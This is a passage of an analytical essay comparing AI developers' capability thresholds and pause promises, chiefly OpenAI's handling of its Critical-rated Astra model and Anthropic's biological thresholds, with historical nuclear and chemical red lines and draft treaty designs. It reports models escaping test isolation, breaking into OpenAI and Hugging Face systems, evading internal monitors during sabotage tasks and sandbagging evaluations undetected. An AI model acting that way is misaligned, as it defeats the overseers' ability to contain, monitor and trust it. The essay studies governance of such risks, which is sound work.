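| "Critical" capability in cybersecurity | OpenAI | A halt until OpenAI specifies strong enough safeguards | OpenAI |
| Lower chemical and biological threshold | Anthropic | Safeguards | Anthropic |
| Higher chemical and biological threshold | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic |
| Beijing statement, 2024 | A group of scientists | AI systems should not have certain abilities | Nobody named |
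| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Public figures and organisations | Governments should agree on red lines by the end of 2026 | Nobody named |

### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has Critical cybersecurity capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. The words "many" and "novel" leave room for judgment, but the definition is much more exact than Obama's red line of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons in Syria.

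The prescribed response was to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Another passage required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Under these passages, OpenAI could end the halt by writing a standard and meeting it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post introducing the document, described the Critical level in terms of the safeguards it required.

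The 2023 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, allowed further development only of models whose remaining risk scored "high" or below after OpenAI had applied its protections. The 2025 halt instead depended on whether OpenAI had specified the protections. Neither version permanently banned work on a model with Critical abilities.

The 2025 framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

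OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi criticised the 2023 version's similar structure for giving nobody a veto over a decision to proceed. The framework set no fixed penalty for breaking its rules, only "appropriate and proportional corrective action" for proven violations.

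Whether OpenAI still has a team for this work is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its unreleased model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

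In one test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts told Astra to attack a widely used browser and gave it no further guidance. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In a separate test, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

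Tests by an outside company, Irregular, were less conclusive. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have used that result to argue that Astra fell short of Critical, just as American presidents read "possess" narrowly so they could keep certifying that Pakistan had no bomb. OpenAI rated Astra Critical anyway, probably in part because the rating didn't prevent the release. Reagan was similarly willing to admit that Pakistan had broken the smuggling law once he could waive the penalty. A developer may also benefit commercially from announcing that its model is exceptionally capable, though here the announcement came with delays and restrictions.

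On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute said this supported the Critical rating OpenAI had given both models. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so real attacks would probably be harder.

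### Whether OpenAI halted

On 7 August OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access, better protection of the model's files and constant monitoring. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra tasks were still paused.

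OpenAI had also been holding back a large training run for future versions of Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it formally declared the model Critical.

OpenAI can argue that it complied. It had only a suspicion on 7 August, specified stricter controls that day, and stopped whatever fell short of them. A stricter reader could answer that the published framework contained no Critical standard, and that "halt further development" naturally means halting all of it. OpenAI's accounts describe pauses in only parts of Astra's development.

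The wording allows either reading, so I would not call this a clear breach.

 In practice, though, the rule worked like a safeguard threshold, and the word "halt" had suggested something stronger.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI stopped some of its training several times in 2026, mostly for other reasons.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | Cause it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face breach | The breach |
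| Some training of its newest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Mainly the breach |
| Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August | Astra's possible Critical rating |
| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The need for safer training conditions and more evidence of good behaviour |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |

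During cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. Astra was not involved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

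OpenAI's explanations of the two-week pause differ slightly. The August post gave both the breach and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down, while the September post tied the pause to the breach. In both accounts, the breach would have been a reason to pause even if the framework had no Critical level.

The September pause had no stated connection to the rating. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the controls that followed. Training is now offline, and OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly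 isolated tasks.

These pauses are evidence that a developer will interrupt expensive training after a visible incident, but weaker evidence that it would do so because of a test score. A break-in at another company, like the discovery of missiles in Cuba, leaves little doubt that something has gone wrong.

OpenAI also adopted a small trigger of its own in August. Its monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the procedure calls for an immediate pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The default is to stop, as it was under the Pressler amendment, and a mistaken pause does little harm because the run can resume. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

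### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI argued that Astra's safeguards had reduced the risk enough to release it. Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

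These are large improvements, but the remaining risk may not be small. If each trick had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That figure overstates the danger because OpenAI has other filters in addition to the model's refusals and can ban users.

The system card gives a stronger reason for caution, because it reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI's monitoring partly relies on reading the model's written reasoning, where Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information. Astra could also do badly on evaluations without being caught when testers told it to. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions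 less often than its predecessor. Even so, Astra's ability to evade monitoring when instructed makes that monitoring less reassuring as a safeguard.

OpenAI's leaders decided that the protections were sufficient based on an internal report. The public version leaves out details that might help attackers. The omission is justified, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the safeguards are adequate than to confirm that OpenAI added them. By November, OpenAI was also offering GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, according to the list of announcements in OpenAI's *Safety*.

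### Rewriting the framework

The 2025 framework said OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached a Critical level, but that didn't happen. On 18 August, when Astra was already under suspicion, the company said it was rewriting the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023. By then, Pachocki's team had seen models do things that the framework's release rules did not address, such as breaking out of a test.

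OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify it.

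Rewriting a rule just as a model reaches its threshold looks like what American officials did with North Korea, when they replaced each crossed line with a later one. The comparison is only partly fair, because the proposed requirement is broader than the old one and would apply to every frontier run, including those below the Critical level. But it is also less definite, because a developer can always produce a document, and somebody still has to decide whether its argument is good enough.

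Critics had raised a similar problem before. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, found its structure more sensible than the original's but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide. The argument over Astra's release has confirmed this weakness.

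### Anthropic's biological thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons. The higher one covers models that could help with novel weapons capable of far more damage than past catastrophes.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. It first took this approach in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had the relevant ability. The measures attached to the threshold are stronger security against theft of the model and filters that block help with such weapons. Anthropic applied safeguards of this kind and released its models, as a safeguard threshold allows.

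Acting before there is proof avoids some of the problems of a red line that can't be verified. Nobody can safely test whether a novice could make a biological weapon with a model's help, so waiting for certainty might mean waiting for an attack. But acting early may also deny researchers harmless help because of a danger that doesn't exist.

OpenAI takes the same precaution with Astra, which it treats as High in biology. On one 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, whether Astra crossed the 80 percent threshold depended on how OpenAI scored its refusals. Astra scored 63 percent if refusals counted as failures and 90 percent if they counted as successes. OpenAI counted them as successes, on the cautious assumption that the model might have been able to answer the questions it refused.

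In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. It offered the model to the public as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and let organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for the Mythos version. That month Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgment but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

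OpenAI's tests for its top biological level measure skills that might contribute to designing a dangerous organism, rather than the ability to design one.

| What the model has to predict | Astra's best score | Score that would suggest Critical ability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will form properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
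| Which coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI set the last three cut-offs provisionally, with help from a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that they are difficult to set. They are arbitrary in the same way as a 3.67 percent limit on uranium enrichment. Astra missed most of the cut-offs by a wide margin, so slightly different numbers would not have changed the result. A later model that scored 0.59 on the second test would be harder to judge.

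### Anthropic's changed promise on pausing

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a weaker one. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to Time magazine, Anthropic would now consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

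Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones could take the lead and make the world less safe. This is a serious argument, and it resembles the one against punishing Pakistan during the Afghan war, because in both cases enforcing the line would damage something the enforcer valued more. It also means the promise is weakest when competition is closest, which is probably when developers will be most tempted to take risks.

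Chris Painter of METR told Time that moving away from fixed thresholds could let danger rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Schelling's example of the child wading into the water illustrates the same problem. But Anthropic announced the change before any of its models had reached the higher biological threshold, and it would have misled the public by leaving in place a promise it no longer intended to keep.

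In August, after OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed. It argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also reported that both companies were restricting or slowing some releases but neither was stopping.

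These companies also judge their own models. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of policies, lists the bodies involved. Anthropic could refer high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind had internal safety councils, and OpenAI had its advisory group. Some of these bodies are more independent than others, but all belong to the company or its governance structure.

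### Lines with no enforcer

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines for AI. In their view, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without human approval and help
- act to increase its power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
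- be able to mislead its makers consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

The scientists named no penalty for crossing a line and nobody to judge whether one had been crossed. Astra can break into well-defended systems without human guidance, so it could presumably do serious financial damage and appears to cross the fourth line, at least with its safeguards off. Its ability to hide poor performance when told to comes close to crossing the fifth. OpenAI could reply that a model with working safeguards isn't "able" to do these things in any practical sense, and nobody has the authority to settle the question. OpenAI's own rule allowed it to release the model with protections, so an ability that crosses the scientists' line can still comply with the company's rule.

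The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments for what the Beijing statement lacked. The Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It gave examples of red lines but left the choice to governments. Like an ultimatum, the Call set a deadline, but its signatories had nothing to threaten governments with for missing it.

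The United States opposed the general idea two days after the launch, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected centralised international control of AI.

By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the Global Call's deadline, governments had not reached the agreement. The closest they came was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. The United States and China did not sign. The Next Web reported that it promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, Al Jazeera reported. A framework finished at the end of that year would come almost eleven months after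 the Global Call's deadline.

A missed deadline with no consequences gives governments little reason to take the next one seriously. The Call may still have helped put the subject on their agendas, and its supporters could say that treaties usually take longer than fifteen months.

Developers have begun to ask for shared limits themselves. Leading companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in the summer, and OpenAI has called for joint action by companies and governments. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a further proposal by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before taking AI past each agreed threshold, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model.

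OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and Anthropic weakened its promise to pause for the same reason. A shared rule would reduce that disadvantage if every major developer followed it. Monitoring is a sensible place to start, given what OpenAI found in Astra. But the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check. One measure it suggests, how well a model predicts text, is continuous, like uranium enrichment, so developers would have to agree on where to stop.

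## How far the comparison between states and AI developers holds

Anyone who treats Syria or North Korea as a warning about AI triggers is making an argument in three steps:

1. Governments often failed to enforce their red lines, for reasons that historians can identify. Usually the line was badly drawn, the judge preferred not to find a breach, or the penalty would have harmed whoever imposed it.
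2. AI triggers share those reasons.
3. AI triggers will therefore tend to go unenforced unless somebody designs them to avoid this.

### Whether the record shows a tendency

The famous red lines may be well known only because they failed. Red lines that worked leave fewer records, so a handful of failures can't show how often red lines fail.

But the argument depends only on enforcement having been less likely where these reasons were present, not on a failure rate. Some comparisons support this. The United States used its leverage over Taiwan but not over Pakistan, whose cooperation it needed in the Afghan war. The evidence is thin, though, because so few cases are alike in other respects.

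In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of compliance with the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". Lamberth and Scharre add that it seems to matter little whether an agreement is legally binding, and that governments mostly comply because they fear retaliation in kind. If so, a promise of restraint lasts as long as someone is able and willing to respond to a breach. When an AI developer makes a promise about its own models, it is often unclear who would respond.

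### Whether nuclear history applies to AI

Many scholars doubt that the comparison holds. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and also summarises criticism of the analogy. Critics argue that nuclear weapons are one class of weapon while AI has uses across the whole economy, that private companies develop AI, that software is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the comparison inflates expectations of how well governments can stop models from spreading. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race more dangerous.

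Lamberth and Scharre share some of these doubts. They think AI is more like electricity than submarines, and that banning all of it would be like nineteenth-century governments declaring "No industrialization".

Hatz replies that a cautionary lesson doesn't require the two technologies to be closely alike, and that finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is itself useful. This is convincing for lessons about who judges whether a line has been crossed and what penalties follow. Reagan was reluctant to certify that Pakistan had a bomb because of how the finding would affect the Afghan war, a reason that had little to do with the physics of uranium. The comparison can also include technologies with many uses. Chlorine has many civilian uses, which is a large part of why the line against Syria's chemical weapons failed to cover it.

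The critics have a stronger case against proposals to copy a nuclear institution. Many of the works Hatz reviewed consider an "IAEA for AI", and most of those also stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its findings, and its inspectors track nuclear material, which they can weigh.

### A promise that binds its maker

A state usually sets a red line to constrain an opponent, who looks for weaknesses of the kind Altman and Miller describe. A developer that sets a capability threshold for its own models both sets the limit and has to stay within it.

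A developer that sets red lines for its own models avoids several of the problems that governments faced. It doesn't have to threaten an opponent or assure it that compliance will be safe. It can examine its own model whenever it likes, while the United States had to rely on intelligence to learn what Pakistan was doing at Kahuta. Stopping a training run doesn't risk a war. Lebovic complained that debates over red lines neglected the opponent's goals, but a developer's main goals, revenue and a lead over its rivals, are fairly plain.

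An AI developer that would gain from crossing a red line also decides whether it has crossed it. The closest precedent is the Pressler amendment, which bound the American government. The amendment was stricter in one respect, because Congress wrote the rule and the president could not change it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their own rules.

Both companies added safeguards when their thresholds called for them, so developers' promises are not worthless. The comparison with unenforced red lines applies mainly to promises to halt, which developers have had fewer occasions to keep or break.

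### Tests in place of measurements

Inspectors can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, and another laboratory can check the result. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can validate against objective standards. AI has no equivalent measurement that would reveal a harmful ability before it causes harm.

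AI tests can also show that a model has crossed a threshold, but not that it hasn't. If a model breaks into a hardened network, it clearly has the ability to do so. If it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly, or the model may have held back. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement under which a model would have to score below some level on tests of AI research skill. It concedes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A developer that wants to continue can always point to the tests its model failed, much as American officials could point to whatever Pakistan still lacked.

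One alternative is to limit the computing used in training, which outsiders can estimate from chips and electricity. Finke prefers such a limit for now, partly because no existing definition of ability levels would withstand deliberate attempts to get around it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty built on limits of this kind. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22.

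The computing used to train a model is a poorer guide to danger than uranium enrichment is. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today could be trained within the 10^24 limit in just over two years. A better centrifuge enriches uranium faster, but making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium still takes the same number of separative work units.

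A limit on training can also miss other ways of gaining ability. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a model can gain abilities without another training run by using more computing power when it answers a question. An early ban on poison gas had a similar gap. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the rules before the First World War forbade gas only when projectiles released it, so they technically allowed Germany's chlorine attack at Ypres, which used canisters. Scher and colleagues try to close such gaps by restricting research as well as training. This broader limit covers more but is much harder to verify, since a few researchers with ordinary computers might break it.

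### Copies

When North Korea moved its fuel rods in 2003, the United States lost track of them, but they still held only enough plutonium for about six bombs. A trained model, by contrast, is a set of files. Anyone who has the files can copy them, so destroying one copy achieves nothing if another exists. Daley writes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model.

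The difference from nuclear programmes is one of degree. Bombing didn't destroy Iran's knowledge of how to build centrifuges, and a copied model still needs chips to run on. Governments that found a breach late could try to control those chips. Scher and colleagues warn that this would be more invasive than monitoring training alone, because inspectors would also have to monitor how people use models. They wanted an agreement in place before anyone had trained a model that was dangerous in use. It is arguably too late for that in cybersecurity, where OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026 and then released it with safeguards.

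Copying strengthens the case for an early trigger, but an early trigger has to rely on weaker evidence, so a false alarm is more likely.

### What a halt costs the leader

A developer or country that halts alone may lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months.

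Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that a halted leader would stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. Let G be the gap in ability, a the follower's own progress each month, and δ the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after T months:

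T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the follower initially gets about 80 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. The leader can then halt for about 12 months before the follower catches up. If the follower learned nothing from the leader, it would catch up in six months.

So a short halt may harm a leader less than it fears. This weakens, but doesn't refute, the argument that a careful developer would lose too much by pausing alone. Gan took the six- and twelve-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. The model also concerns two countries, and rival companies in one country may be closer together.

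### When the penalty is to resume the race

If both countries pause, each can answer cheating by restarting its own programme. This is what Iklé called a restorative response, and he thought it couldn't deter cheating. In Gan's model the threat of restarting can deter it, because both countries would rather pause than race, and a country caught cheating loses the pause.

| Outcome for one country | Value in Gan's example |
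|---|---|
| It cheats and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other cheats | 0.6 |

With these values, a country gains nothing by cheating if it has a 32 percent chance of being caught in time, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. The threat to restart is also believable, because racing is worth more to the other country than waiting. For Perry in 1994, by contrast, carrying out the threat could easily have been worse than doing nothing.

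This is the most encouraging difference between an AI pause and the nuclear cases, but it depends on invented values. A government that expected to win the race would value racing more highly and might cheat despite the risk. Deterrence can also fail, and at a 32 percent chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would go uncaught 68 percent of the time. The penalty also restarts the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

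The time available for a response also shrinks. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months even while research is paused, so a country that cheated could advance faster the later it started. The time the trailing country needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A rule that inspectors must find cheating within ten months would work at first but fail a year later. Iran's breakout time shrank for a similar reason, as its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew while the enrichment level stayed the same.

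Faster detection costs more, and in the example the pause stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, this limit rises to 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the pause is never worth it. If the follower also matches the leader's safety research, the original limit rises to about 25 months.

Gan concedes that cheating might not win the race in this model. Even if the follower cheats throughout a 36-month pause, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because a government could use it against its rival.

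### Companies and their suppliers

A government can send inspectors to a company on its own territory, fine it or order it to stop, none of which it could do to North Korea. AI chips also come from only a few companies. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to their production. This resembles the South Korean case, where Washington could approach the French seller of the reprocessing plant as well as the buyer.

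Employees may also help by reporting violations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, and their draft would protect employees who report violations and offer them asylum. Some employees already want limits. IFP, an American policy institute, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

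This advantage has limits. China is developing its own chip industry, and chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. The draft treaty would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored site. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a cluster just above the limit would be fairly easy to hide.

A government may also not want to stop a company, even if it can. The United States could have cut off aid to Pakistan at any time but chose not to for five years. A government that hopes its own companies will beat a rival's likewise has a reason to overlook a breach. The United States was willing to act against South Korea and Taiwan partly because it wanted nothing from their nuclear programmes.

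### How proposed agreements treat a breach

Even if AI triggers share the weaknesses of red lines, better design may not help. Daley says verification can't create an interest in restraint where none exists, and the same is true of drafting. In Resolution 2397, the UN Security Council promised further limits on North Korea's oil, but Russia and China vetoed them when they came due.

The design of a trigger can still change what happens when governments disagree or hesitate. The snapback mechanism restored sanctions on Iran when an ordinary resolution would almost certainly have failed. Three proposals for AI partly follow this approach.

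| Proposal | Who finds a breach | What follows without a new decision |
|---|---|---|
| Finke's limit on training compute | Not assigned to anyone | No penalty. The limit lapses after five years unless the signatories agree on what comes next |
| The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | A council that initially consists of the United States and China, advised by a technical body | Owners must switch off chips whose use the technical body can't verify |
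| Daley's example of a US–Chinese agreement | A joint secretariat gathers the evidence, but Daley leaves open who would rule on it | Penalties that both governments set in advance, if somebody applies them |

Finke's plan reverses the usual trigger by limiting training from the start and loosening the limit if training is found to have become safe enough. Doubt about safety would therefore keep the limit in place, whereas doubt about Pakistan's bomb allowed American aid to continue. But the agreement would last only five years. In that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, and if the signatories couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government that wanted to resume training would then only have to refuse to agree.

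Finke offers less protection against a breach. He assumes that violations might lead to sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, as under most treaties, so a dispute like the one over Russia's 9M729 missile could go on for years. He leaves aside what to do about a withdrawal that other signatories consider illegitimate, such as North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Security Council did nothing about for more than three years. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

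Scher and colleagues give more attention to enforcement. When Iran removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment in June 2022, the agency lost track of its centrifuge production and no penalty followed automatically. Under the draft treaty, an owner who blocked monitoring would have to switch off the chips. That is a good default because the owner would lose the use of the chips by concealing what they were doing. But if the owner refused to switch them off, other governments would again have to decide what to do.

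The council is the weak point. All its members must consent to an inspection of a suspected site, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself, as with the Security Council veto. If the council finds a violation, it may impose penalties listed in the draft but does not have to.

The draft also lets any member act alone. A member with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty may sabotage or bomb the chips as a last resort, and the council reviews the action afterwards. This gets around the veto, but it brings back the problem with Israel's attacks on Iraq and Iran, where the attacker itself decided whether an attack was justified. Members also promise not to retaliate. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to keep that promise if the other bombed its data centres, and both have far more nuclear weapons than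 North Korea.

A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and first hand over or disable its advanced chips. North Korea kept its fuel rods when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The rule addresses the right problem, but a government leaving to build advanced AI would have little reason to obey it. Scher and colleagues accept that penalties didn't stop North Korea. They suggest stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's chips. The switches would make a penalty quick and easy to impose, but each side would have to trust the other not to use them in an unrelated dispute.

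### Daley's three warnings

Daley imagines a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China declare large training runs to each other and allow monitoring of them. This would provide warning without limiting how capable the models could become. Setting penalties in advance, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access, would avoid a debate like the one that followed the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar, when American officials could not agree on a response.

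The three warnings concern the evidence:

- Proof of compliance and secrets tend to come together. An inspector who checks how a data centre uses its chips may also learn about military work or a company's best methods.
- Better tools for monitoring are also better tools for spying. Software that spots a forbidden training run might also work out when a rival's next model will be ready.
- Governments decide how much proof is enough, and science doesn't settle it for them. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither figure came from seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

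Daley mainly argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more proof, which requires more access. Similarly, Adelman and the State Department had much the same evidence about Pakistan but disagreed about how much was enough.

Others are more hopeful. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing government or company secrets. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* also finds workable approaches, but predicts severe political obstacles to the detailed regulation of AI in weapons. Daley accepts that such tools may reduce the leakage of secrets, and notes that researchers have measured and reduced it in six limited tasks. Nobody has yet shown that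 the tools would work against a determined government.

Verification is only part of the problem. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Quantify* that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance, but the United States had convincing evidence about the 9M729 missile and still could not get Russia to give it up.

Daley wants governments, companies and independent scientists to start testing verification methods together before any treaty exists. The precedent is a group of scientific experts who worked for two decades on methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. Daley says an AI version would have to work much faster. In Gan's example, a pause at the monitoring costs assumed for today would stop being worthwhile in its second year.
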